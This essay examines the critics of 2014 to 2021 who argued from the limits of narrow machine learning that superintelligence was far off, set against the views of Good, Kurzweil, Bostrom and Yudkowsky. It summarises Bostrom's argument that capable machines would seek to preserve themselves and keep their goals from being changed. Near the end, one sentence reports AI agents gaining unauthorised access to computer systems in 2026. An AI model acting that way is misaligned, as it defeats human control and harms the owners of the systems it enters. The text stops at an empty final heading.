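# The stated limits of narrow machine learning and the case against imminent superintelligence

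## What critics meant by narrow systems, and the claims they disputed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or planning a route. Since about 2012 most of its progress has come from machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than following rules written by an engineer. The programs of the 2010s were often very good at one task but unable to do others. Between about 2014 and 2021 many researchers took this as evidence that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field, was not near.

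The critics were responding to public alarm about superintelligence. In 2015, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opened a debate by citing Google's self-driving cars, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and Apple's Siri as signs of recent progress. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) includes these examples alongside warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking.

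### The systems the critics had before them

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. Image classifiers are the standard example. In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto won a large image-recognition contest with a program trained on about 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. During training, the program guessed a category for each photograph. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculated how much each of the program's internal numbers had contributed to the error, and the training procedure adjusted them all slightly to reduce it.

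That program was a neural network made of layers of simple units, called "deep" because it had many layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve to the next layer. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017), in *AI Dangers*, credited the sudden success of such networks to faster processors and larger data sets. But they noted that nearly all the advances needed large amounts of labelled data, and most data has no labels.

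In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, such as points in a game, rather than from right answers. It tries actions and shifts towards those that brought more reward. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought, used this method to train a program to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Its AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined reinforcement learning with learning from examples. It first studied about 30 million positions from human games, then improved by playing against itself. During a match, it also searched through possible continuations. A year later, AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from the rules and self-play, without using human games.

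In voice assistants, a supervised network turned speech into text, another component predicted which of a fixed list of requests the user was making, and a hand-coded routine set the timer or fetched the weather.

### What "narrow" describes

A narrow system is trained or built for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing Go or labelling images. The word "narrow" can describe the training task, the resulting range of skills, or how engineers built the system, so a system can be narrow in one sense but not another.

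| System | Task in training | Skills that resulted | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (chess, 1997) | Little or none | Chess | Designed by hand for chess |
| Image classifier (2012) | Match labels to photographs | Labelling photographs | A network type that suits many kinds of data |
| Atari player | Raise the score in one game | That game | One design for every game, a fresh network for each |
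| AlphaZero | Win one game | That game | One design for three games, a fresh network for each |
| Voice assistant | Several separate tasks | A list of everyday requests | Parts joined by hand-written routines |
| Large language model (from 2020) | Predict the next piece of text | Translation, summary, code, answers to questions | One network for everything |

When writers before the deep-learning boom described narrow systems, they had in mind how the systems were built. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, described the best programs of their day as having a "deliberately-programmed competence only in a single, restricted domain". Deep Blue had become world champion at chess but could not play checkers. They compared such programs with animals: a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can learn the other's work, while a person can learn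 both by watching. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, meant the range of skills when he spoke of "narrow savants that can do one thing super well" in *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a 2016 interview in Scientific American. Dubhashi and Lappin meant the tasks, which they contrasted with "more general learning tasks, which require complex reasoning".

The difference matters for forecasting. If a system is narrow because engineers built it by hand for one domain, every new skill requires more engineering, and reaching generality will take a long time. If only the training task is narrow, a better choice of task might widen the skills all at once. AlphaZero fits the first description badly, since nobody programmed its chess strategy. The language model in the last row doesn't fit it at all. Predicting the next piece of text is as restricted a task as labelling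 photographs, yet it produces a wide range of skills. A critic who inferred from the narrow products of 2016 that the method itself was narrow needed a further argument for that claim.

In the critics' debate, the opposite of a narrow system was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Bostrom and Yudkowsky presented the term as an emerging name for "real" AI, and generality as what existing AI lacked. Etzioni's "human-level AI" also required physical abilities, since it had to be able to play Go, cross the street and make a decent omelette. A general-purpose model falls between a narrow system and AGI. It is trained on broad data, and people use it for many tasks without rebuilding it for each. It need not match people at most of those tasks, so its existence does not by itself show that AGI has arrived.

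The usual definition of superintelligence goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from scientific discovery to sound judgement and dealing with other people. The definition leaves open what the intellect consists of and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no single person can, they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

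### Good, Kurzweil and Bostrom

The oldest of the disputed claims came from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose argument the writer Vernor Vinge quotes nearly in full in *Technological Singularity*. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

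This claim is conditional and gives no date. Good separately predicted that, more probably than not, someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and that forecast failed. He was closer about what it would be made of, since in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he expected it to "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry". The conditional could be false if improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. The missed deadline and the shortcomings of Siri don't bear on it.

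Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition, did give dates, which he based on hardware trends. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how much computing speed $1,000 had bought in 49 machines over the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the mid-1960s, and about every year when he wrote. His model assumes that computing power V is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these assumptions give dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, c rises with time and growth becomes double exponential.

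He then estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains combined around 2049. Errors in the brain estimate didn't trouble him much. On his own assumptions that was reasonable, because if computing power doubles every year, a tenfold error moves the date by a little over three years.

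The weak point in Kurzweil's argument is software. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and for the rest he relied chiefly on scanning the brain and copying its design. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument of his 2005 book, which predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test (conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's) by 2029 and that the "singularity", a profound break in human capability, will come around 2045. It objects that Kurzweil showed software understanding to be growing fast in some sense but never put that growth on the same timeline as hardware, so his argument gives no reason to expect both to be ready at the same time. That objection seems correct. The general-purpose models of the 2020s needed enormous hardware, but they did not come from brain scans. Kurzweil has kept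 to his date. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of his later book, quotes him as still expecting people to extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045".

Bostrom's position changed more. In 1998 he made his own case, based on hardware, for expecting superintelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century. By 2014, in the book *Superintelligence*, he was arguing for preparation, and his argument did not depend on an early date. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) lays out the steps of that argument. Human-level machine intelligence has "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century", with a real chance of arriving much sooner or much later, and superintelligence might follow fairly soon after it. Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not want what people want. Yet machines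 with very different goals would have the same reasons to acquire resources, preserve themselves and keep their goals from being changed. A superintelligence with carelessly chosen goals would therefore be catastrophic, and working out how to choose them well is hard enough to justify starting decades ahead.

The book makes Good's conditional about an intelligence explosion more exact by saying that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of further improvement. Some doubters challenged this part of the argument directly. Brundage quotes the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who saw mathematical reasons why growing complexity might one day stall AI research, leaving computers no smarter than people with faster access to knowledge. This objection to superintelligence doesn't depend on what the systems of 2015 could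 do.

### Possible, likely this century, imminent

Much of the dispute came from conflating claims of very different strength. "Possible" means only that neither logic nor physics rules out superintelligence, "likely this century" means that it has a better than even chance of arriving by 2100, and "imminent" means that it is expected within about ten years.

Hardly any critics denied that AI could threaten humanity. Dubhashi and Lappin accepted the possibility but complained that the case for existential risk rested on little else. They judged the probability "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future". Etzioni told Scientific American that AI could absolutely spell doom for humanity over a thousand years, but that the risks Musk talked about were "decades away if not centuries".

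None of the famous claims was a prediction of imminent superintelligence when it was made. In 1965, Good allowed 35 years for his prediction. In 2005, Kurzweil allowed 24 years for the Turing test and 40 for the singularity, although the first of those dates was getting close by the time the critics wrote. Bostrom explicitly disclaimed imminence. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell's 2016 reply to Etzioni, quotes Bostrom as writing that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that shared Bostrom's worry, took the same position. Its 2014 piece *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* bases the case on the expectation that making AGI safe would take several decades of work, not on Moore's law (the steady growth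 in the power of chips) or on AGI arriving within a decade or two.

Both camps cited surveys of experts. Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when a computer would be as smart as people in the broad sense. None chose the next ten years, about 67% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Bostrom had helped to survey experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) on when they expected high-level machine intelligence and what risks they saw in it. According to MIRI, the median answers of the most-cited researchers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom and MIRI's own writer thought those dates were, if anything, too early.

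Dafoe and Russell argued, correctly, that the two surveys agree. A group whose median date for even odds is 2050 will mostly choose "more than 25 years" when asked in 2016, as Russell himself did. Etzioni added the judgement that anything beyond 25 years is past the foreseeable horizon. His real disagreement with Bostrom was over that judgement, which cannot be drawn from a survey. The expert medians are also hard to reconcile with a flat dismissal, because a 10% chance within ten years is not small for an event of this size. The limits of current systems are much more relevant to how soon AGI might come than to whether to prepare for something thirty years off.

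### How developers make a general-purpose model

The models that now test the critics' arguments come out of a process with four main steps.

Developers begin with self-supervised pretraining, which hides part of the data and trains the network to predict it from the rest, so nobody has to label the data. For a language model, the hidden part is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model gives every possible token a probability, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −log p over an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Learning spelling and grammar lowers this average only so far. To lower it further, the model has to learn facts, styles and some of the reasoning that connects one sentence with the next.

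Optimists as well as critics had seen the lack of detailed error signals as an obstacle. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that backpropagation worked for networks of a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and that outside a few specialised tasks it was unclear where the error signals would come from. Ordinary text turned out to contain them, which removed the obstacle.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. To make it helpful, developers tune it on instructions paired with good responses. They then usually collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better and use reinforcement learning to make the model produce more answers like the preferred ones.

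Reinforcement learning on reasoning comes next. The model receives problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests. It writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. AlphaZero learned on the same principle, but the rules of the game determined success instead of a checking program.

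Finally, developers connect the model to tools. The model writes a command to search the web, run a program or click a button. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Many developers now also include tools in the reinforcement learning.

None of these steps was yet a way of making a general-purpose model when Etzioni gave his interview in 2016 or when Dubhashi and Lappin published in February 2017. Researchers had neural networks that predicted words, and they had reinforcement learning, but nobody had shown that one large pretrained network could do hundreds of tasks. Dubhashi and Lappin described the field accurately when they called unsupervised learning, the learning from unlabelled data that pretraining now supplies, "a major open challenge". OpenAI released its first GPT model about sixteen months later, in 2018, and GPT-3, which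 could do many tasks from a few examples in its input, in 2020, so critics who wrote towards the end of the period could take pretraining into account. Tuning on instructions spread in 2021 and 2022 and reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022. Tool use became routine in commercial models from 2023, and large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning arrived with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024.

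## How a present limit becomes an argument that general AI is far off

That an image classifier needs a million labelled photographs is a fact about image classifiers. Getting from there to "superintelligence is nothing to worry about" takes several more premises, and the critics rarely wrote them all down. In full, the argument from limits goes like this:

1. Today's systems lack some capacity C, such as learning from a few examples.
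2. General intelligence needs C.
3. Known methods will not supply C, even if developers scale them up with more data, larger networks and more computation.
4. The missing method will take a long time to find.
5. So general AI is not near.
6. So concern about superintelligence is premature.

Experiments can settle whether today's systems lack C, but whether general intelligence needs C depends on what general intelligence consists of, which researchers disagree about. The claims about scaling and the missing method are forecasts. The final step also relies on an unlisted premise that people can prepare for general AI in less time than remains before it arrives.

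The argument also needs all of its premises to be true. Someone who is 80% sure of each of steps 2, 3 and 4, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% sure of all three. If any of them is false, general AI may still be far off, but this argument gives no reason to think so.

### Labelled data, specialised tasks and the missing loop

In 2017 Dubhashi and Lappin called the jump from deep learning to superintelligence "more than fanciful" and gave three reasons, all of which were true at the time. The recent advances depended on labelled data, they concerned specialised tasks, and the algorithms did not improve themselves in the recursive loop that I. J. Good had imagined.

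The lack of a self-improvement loop in narrow systems is weaker evidence against imminent superintelligence than it appears. I. J. Good expected self-improvement only from a machine that was already better than people at designing machines. His argument gave no reason to expect an image classifier to redesign itself, so the classifier's failure to do so doesn't count against him.

The reliance on labels and specialised tasks is more relevant, because a general learner would have to learn without labels and go beyond specialised tasks. Dubhashi and Lappin quoted three leaders of deep learning, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, on what else it would need. The three expected major progress from systems that combine learned representations with complex reasoning. Their prediction describes what was missing but not how long it would take to find.

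Their one remark about pace undercuts their conclusion. They wrote that progress in AI comes in "irregular, and often unanticipated spurts". They meant this as an objection to Kurzweil's smooth exponential curves, and it is a valid one. But if breakthroughs come without warning, the lack of one in 2017 was weak evidence about 2020, when GPT-3 showed how much a network could learn from unlabelled text.

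They also held that AI was too immature for anyone to credibly assess its risks, whereas the science of climate change and gene editing is good enough to support estimates. Yet they put the probability of superintelligence in the foreseeable future at close to zero, and by their own argument that estimate isn't credible.

### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, thought people were misreading what machines had already done. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) distinguished a machine's performance on a task from the competence a person who performed the same task would have.

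Chess was his first example. Programs that ran on a laptop ranked higher than any human player ever had, but they could not explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with fewer good options. They could teach people the game only by playing against them.

Brooks's second example was a program that could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also say how a baby's parts fit together and where the baby is in the picture. The program could do neither. It might label a collage of body parts as a baby, and a robot could not have used its output to work out where to hold the bottle. Brooks says people overestimate such programs because they assume the machine can also do everything else that a person who gave the same answer could do.

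That is a good reason not to infer general ability from one impressive result, but it gives no reason to think that general AI is far off. Brooks partly recognised this. Researchers were working to add attention and spatial structure to deep learning, and he wrote that "we really have no idea how hard it will be", how long it would take, or whether the approach would reach a dead end. He recalled that many researchers had been sure that backpropagation had no future, and that they had been wrong. Still, he concluded that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded", and compared them to expecting warp drives because car engines had become more efficient. Not knowing how long the work would take should have left him uncertain about the timing, rather than confident of a long wait.

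In a 2018 essay that AI Impacts quotes at length, Brooks suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years. He compared it to detecting gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and nobody detected until 2015, and to controlled fusion, which had been forty years away for more than sixty years. He suspected that AI was a similar problem, but harder. Dafoe and Russell had already chosen a different precedent. In September 1933 Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The history of science has plenty of both kinds of case, and neither Brooks nor Dafoe and Russell gave a rule for deciding which kind AI belongs to.

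### Etzioni's four warning signs

By 2020 Oren Etzioni had changed the form of his argument. In *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?*, an interview published that October by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), he said he had grown tired of speculative debates over whether superintelligence was a long way off or could come in five years. "It's very hard to prove a negative," he said. So he looked for events that would show that general AI was closer than he thought. Until they happened, he would regard it as hypothetical and decades, "maybe even centuries out".

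He had listed these events that February in an MIT Technology Review essay, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. He called them canaries, after the birds whose collapse warned miners of gas:

- **Choosing what to learn.** In machine learning, people frame the problem and prepare the data, and the machine does only the "last mile" of statistical work. Etzioni compared it to a baby penguin that eats fish its parents have caught and chewed. A program that formulated its own learning problems would be the first sign.
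- **Driving.** Self-driving cars would have to reach human level, including in rare situations such as a wheelchair user crossing the street.
- **Medicine.** An AI doctor would have to interview patients, deal with complications and consult colleagues, as well as read scans.
- **Conversation.** Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on "because it is too large" and asked what to do. Alexa didn't know. A substantive dialogue on a rich topic would be the fourth sign.

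He left out victories at Go, poker and video games because most of the intelligence in them came from human engineers. He also left out the full Turing test because he thought a machine that passed it would already have reached human level. Language models have since learned to answer the trophy question, and the other three signs have appeared in part.

This is a better argument than a bare list of limits, because Etzioni said in advance what would change his mind. But waiting for the first sign is safe only if it comes early enough for people to prepare before general AI arrives. Etzioni asserted that there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and to decide which red lines AI must not cross, but gave no reason for thinking so.

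His choice of signs makes the gap harder to defend. An AI doctor would need something like human ability "across a wide range of tasks and unanticipated circumstances", which is close to a definition of general AI. The closer a sign is to general AI, the more reliable it is, but the less warning it gives.

*Response to Oren Etzioni*, a 2020 reply on LessWrong, agrees with much of Etzioni's essay and even thinks that no machine will formulate its own learning problems within ten years. But it expects general AI to follow soon after machines can do that, or can do a doctor's job, and asks why anyone should wait until then to prepare.

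Etzioni also defended his position by comparing the case for preparing to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes it "rational" to act on a very improbable belief. The reply was that people fasten seatbelts and insure houses against events much less likely than the early arrival of human-level AI. Whether the comparison holds therefore depends on how probable early arrival is, which the two sides already disagreed about.

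*New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum in the same month, offered him some support. Its author thought developers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before driverless cars and AI doctors could come into practical use. That might leave less preparation to do, though the author said that whether such solutions would carry over to general AI was a separate debate. A year later, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for identifying early warning signs that governments could use.

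### Inventories of what was missing

Others tried to list everything deep learning lacked. The best-known list is by Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, who set out ten concerns in *Deep Learning* (2018).

| Concern about deep learning | Marcus's illustration |
|---|---|
| It needs too much data | A person learns from one definition what a "schmister" is (a sister aged between 10 and 21) |
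| It is shallow and transfers little | A program trained on the Atari game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle |
| It has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Networks treated a sentence as a string of words, not as clauses inside clauses |
| It struggles with open-ended inference | Programs could find an answer stated in a passage but did much worse when they had to add background knowledge |
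| It is opaque | A network has millions of parameters, and none carries a label that a person could read |
| It makes little use of prior knowledge | A network learned how block towers fall from images alone, with no access to Newton's laws |
| It does not inherently separate causes from correlations | Height and vocabulary rise together in children, but growing taller doesn't teach words |
| It presumes a stable world | Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 flu season |
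| Its answers are often untrustworthy | Networks mistook lightly defaced stop signs for speed limit signs |
| It is hard to engineer with | Aircraft designers can guarantee how components behave, and machine-learning engineers cannot |

Marcus wrote "thus far" in nine of his ten headings. He wanted researchers to keep deep learning but combine it with other tools, especially symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to variables. His main reason was that networks did well on cases close to their training examples and broke down on cases further away. Marcus believed something essential was missing but did not say that finding it would take long. He thought "major progress might quickly follow" if researchers could build systems that set their own goals and reasoned abstractly. He mentioned apocalyptic fears only in one aside, where he said they still seemed to be science fiction.

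*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens Marcus's review to a survey by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus during an earlier wave of enthusiasm for AI. Marcus went back to a piece he had written for The New Yorker five years before and found that many of its complaints still held. When complaints hold for years, that is some evidence that a problem is hard, but it is weaker evidence about a method that few people have yet tried at scale.

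Set against the six steps, the critics' texts look like this:

| Step | Dubhashi and Lappin | Brooks, 2015 | Etzioni, 2020 | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems lack C | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted |
| General intelligence needs C | Asserted on others' authority | Unstated | Implied by the choice of signs | Asserted |
| Scaling will not supply C | Asserted with little argument | Left open | Unstated | Argued |
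| The missing method will take long | Unstated | Left open | Asserted without argument | Unstated |
| General AI is not near | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | No date given |
| Concern is premature | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Said in an aside |

None of the four argues that the missing method will take long to find, and without that premise they show only that a method is missing.

The same gap appears in a broader collection, AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, which Robert Long and Asya Bergal compiled in 2019. They defined "current methods" as known techniques, with no "qualitatively new ideas", and human-level AI as machines that, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They included any work that plausibly supported pessimism, whether or not its authors were pessimists.

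Most entries on the list concern the methods themselves. Two are the need for innate knowledge and for more data than anyone can supply. Six more are capacities that current methods might be unable to produce: causal models, compositionality, symbolic rules, hierarchical structure, transfer and common sense. Long and Bergal noted that a reader could reject any of these six by denying either that human-level intelligence needs the capacity or that current methods can't provide it.

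The remaining entries treat AI as one research field among others. Some tasks that researchers set decades ago, such as manipulating objects with a robot arm, were still unsolved. Earlier researchers had wrongly predicted that the methods of their day would be enough. Some sciences have taken centuries. These are the only arguments in the collection that address how long general AI might take. They don't depend on any particular limit of deep learning, so a critic could have made them equally well about a system with none of Marcus's ten defects.

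In interviews in 2019 and early 2020, Carla Zoe Cremer asked 25 experts what might prevent deep learning from leading to high-level machine intelligence. She defined this as performing like an average adult on tests of the abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest were philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians, neuroscientists and an engineer. Together they named 40 limitations. She did not choose the experts to be a representative sample, and some of the limitations overlap, so the total is not very informative.

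Her account of why the experts disagreed is more useful. She traced much of it to five open questions:

- **Abstraction:** do neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- **Generalisation:** is their success on new data a reason for optimism?
- **Explanatory models:** does intelligence need compact causal models of the world, and can deep learning build them?
- **Planning:** will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
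- **Intervention:** must a system learn by acting in a complex, real environment?

Optimists and pessimists often pointed to the same missing skills. Pessimists thought machines would need new insights to acquire them, while optimists replied either that deep learning could acquire the skill or that intelligence didn't require it. Long and Bergal had allowed for both replies.

### Whether scaling could supply the missing capacity

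The optimists Cremer interviewed thought that new abilities, such as reasoning and planning, might emerge as networks grew. One believed that existing techniques "would certainly work given evolutionary amounts of compute". A pessimist called that kind of extrapolation "blind faith unsupported by facts".

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had given the optimists' view its best-known form. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". Sutton argued that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, so they try to improve their programs by building in human knowledge. That helps for the length of a typical project, and then much more computation becomes available.

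Sutton used chess as one of his examples and drew the opposite conclusion from Brooks, who held that a computer's defeat of the world champion in 1997 brought machines no closer to competence in chess. According to Sutton, most computer chess researchers had tried to build in human understanding of the game. When massive search won instead, they "were not good losers", and complained that brute force might have won this time but was not a general strategy.

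If Sutton is right, a test of today's network does not show what the method can do, because the same method may succeed at a larger size. But his lesson is an induction from past cases, and it does not predict which abilities will appear or at what scale. For example, more search made Deep Blue superhuman at chess but did not help it play checkers. Scaling improves what a method is already suited to, so whether it also brings generality depends on the method.

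In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks later gave another reason for doubt. Chess is a closed world where no unexpected piece appears, but drivers can meet blizzards, tumbleweed and drifting plastic bags. People deal with these by using abilities that have nothing to do with driving. Without such abilities, he argued, engineers have to train a system for every rare case, and more computing power won't let them cover every case.

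The results of text prediction have since settled part of this dispute in favour of scaling. Marcus thought it useful to train networks on unlabelled data, for example by having them predict the next frame of a video, but he saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Developers applied the same idea to text, and the resulting models draw inferences that are not stated in the text they are given. He was right that they would need a lot of data, and the amount grew enormously. Etzioni was more cautious on this point than his essay suggests. In the Stanford HAI interview, he said that GPT-3 did not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does, but he asked whether deep learning might still be an alternative route to intelligence, as a Boeing 747 flies without being much like a bird.

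### Whether a distant date makes concern premature

Even if the critics were right that general AI was decades away, concern about it would be premature only if preparation could wait. Dafoe and Russell denied that it could, and compared waiting to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are more than 25 years away. Bostrom's case for preparing never assumed that general AI would arrive soon, so critics could not rebut it by showing that general AI was far off.

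Etzioni's 2016 survey became the main evidence in this dispute. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent a single question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf in March 2016. The question, which came with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, was "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

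According to the subtitle of Etzioni's article, few of the people who should know believe AI is a threat to humanity. But Etzioni had not asked them about threats, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out. Bostrom had asked his respondents, and more than half saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That would also overstate the result, since a fellow who expected it in a thousand years, or who only thought it more likely than not, would also have ticked "more than 25 years". In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said "time will tell" about the remaining differences, but still maintained that claims about risk need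 data.

Such surveys are harder to compare than either side acknowledged, because they set different thresholds. Etzioni's fellows estimated when superintelligence would arrive. The survey of top-cited scientists described in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) used a much lower threshold, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

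AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a threshold between these two. Of 1,634 researchers, 352 replied, and Slate Star Codex, a blog that reviewed the results, judged them a fairer cross-section of mainstream opinion than Bostrom's survey. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching the threshold within 45 years. Individual answers ranged from high confidence that it would happen within a decade to a 10% chance by the end of the century. Because the experts disagreed so widely, their median is a poor basis for reassurance.

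Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued that people cannot rely on a plan to start worrying once the evidence becomes clear, because it never will become clear in the way this plan requires. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts from a psychology experiment in which smoke enters a room. A student sitting alone responds 75% of the time. Yudkowsky says that people in a group hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people respond to it readily because nobody looks foolish for leaving when it rings. He argued that no event will play that role for general AI.

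Yudkowsky also wrote in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that historically, even to scientists close to the work, important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up". A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter objected that AI had instead seemed ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Both observations are true. If experts expect a technology too early in some decades and too late in others, their sense of how far off it is carries little information. That weakens the case for alarm at any given moment, but it does more to weaken the case for waiting until experts feel alarmed.

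Some critics said that useful work on safety was impossible so long before the technology existed. Yudkowsky replied with a list of research papers that had already identified things to do. Two of the sceptics, Dubhashi and Lappin, had already conceded that early work was worthwhile. They praised one of the listed papers, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, for grounding concerns in real machine-learning research and for starting a discussion of practical ways to build systems that operate safely.

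The remaining complaint was about attention. Dubhashi and Lappin thought that automation threatened a large share of jobs and that public policy should deal with that first. Etzioni called talk of superintelligence a distraction from the problems of employment and biased algorithms in courts and banks. This worry about priorities is reasonable and would remain so even if general AI were near. But neither text offers evidence that work on one problem had taken money or people from the other.

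In 2026, AI agents gained access to real computer systems without authorisation. Those agents fell well short of superintelligence, so control problems that the critics had expected only in the distant future occurred before superintelligence existed.

### When a harder test is a fair one

People on the optimistic side often complain that critics move the goalposts. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explainer on Yudkowsky's essay, lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent general AI, including chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving. It counts all of them as achieved and observes that hardly anyone took them as the signal. It also notes that no indicator ever had wide agreement. This greatly weakens the complaint, because critics who never accepted chess as a test of general intelligence are not moving the goalposts when they discount Deep Blue.

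Someone who accepted a test can still fairly replace it if a machine passed without the ability the test was meant to detect. Showing this takes evidence beyond the pass itself, usually from altered versions of the same questions. Marcus describes a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen programs that answered questions about short passages. When they inserted irrelevant sentences into the passages, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. It was then fair to ask for a harder reading test, because the original had not measured reading ability reliably.

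An objection to a test also deserves more weight if it is made before a machine passes the test. A commenter on the 2020 LessWrong reply noted that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had raised the best score by a language model on questions like Etzioni's trophy puzzle from 63% to 71%, while people scored about 92%. Another commenter answered that even a human-level score wouldn't impress them much, because the format was so rigid that developers could aim at it directly. They would put more trust in a long interrogation by an expert.

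Replacing one stated limit with another becomes evasion when no result could count against the new one. In his *Three Laws*, Brooks says that language models "cannot reason at all" because they are not doing what people do when they reason. If the human process is part of the definition, no score on any reasoning problem can refute him, but his claim also no longer implies anything about what the models will be able to do. AI Impacts left such arguments out of its list because a machine with human-level output would transform the world whatever went on inside it. Brooks also makes a testable prediction, that people who call what the models do reasoning will make "gross failures in predicting how well the technology will work".

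Probability theory settles what a passed test requires of a critic who accepted it. Let N be the claim that general AI is near, and S the event that a warning sign has appeared. Then

P(N) = P(N | S) · P(S) + P(N | not S) · P(not S).

The overall probability that general AI is near is a weighted average of its probability with a given warning sign and its probability without it. If the absence of the sign lowers that probability, its presence must raise it. Etzioni therefore cannot treat the fact that his canaries have not collapsed as evidence that general AI is far off and then treat their collapse as irrelevant. He can say that one sign should move the estimate only a little, and how much depends on how often he would expect that sign to appear even if general AI were far off.

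Marcus was better prepared than most critics for later progress in AI because he proposed his tests in advance. A system would have to answer open-ended questions about any video or text, reason about science, apply what it learned in one game to another, and build things like tents and IKEA shelves from instructions. "No one challenge is likely to be sufficient," he wrote, so if a machine passed one test, he would have to adjust his position but not concede the argument.

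## Learning from few examples and learning after deployment

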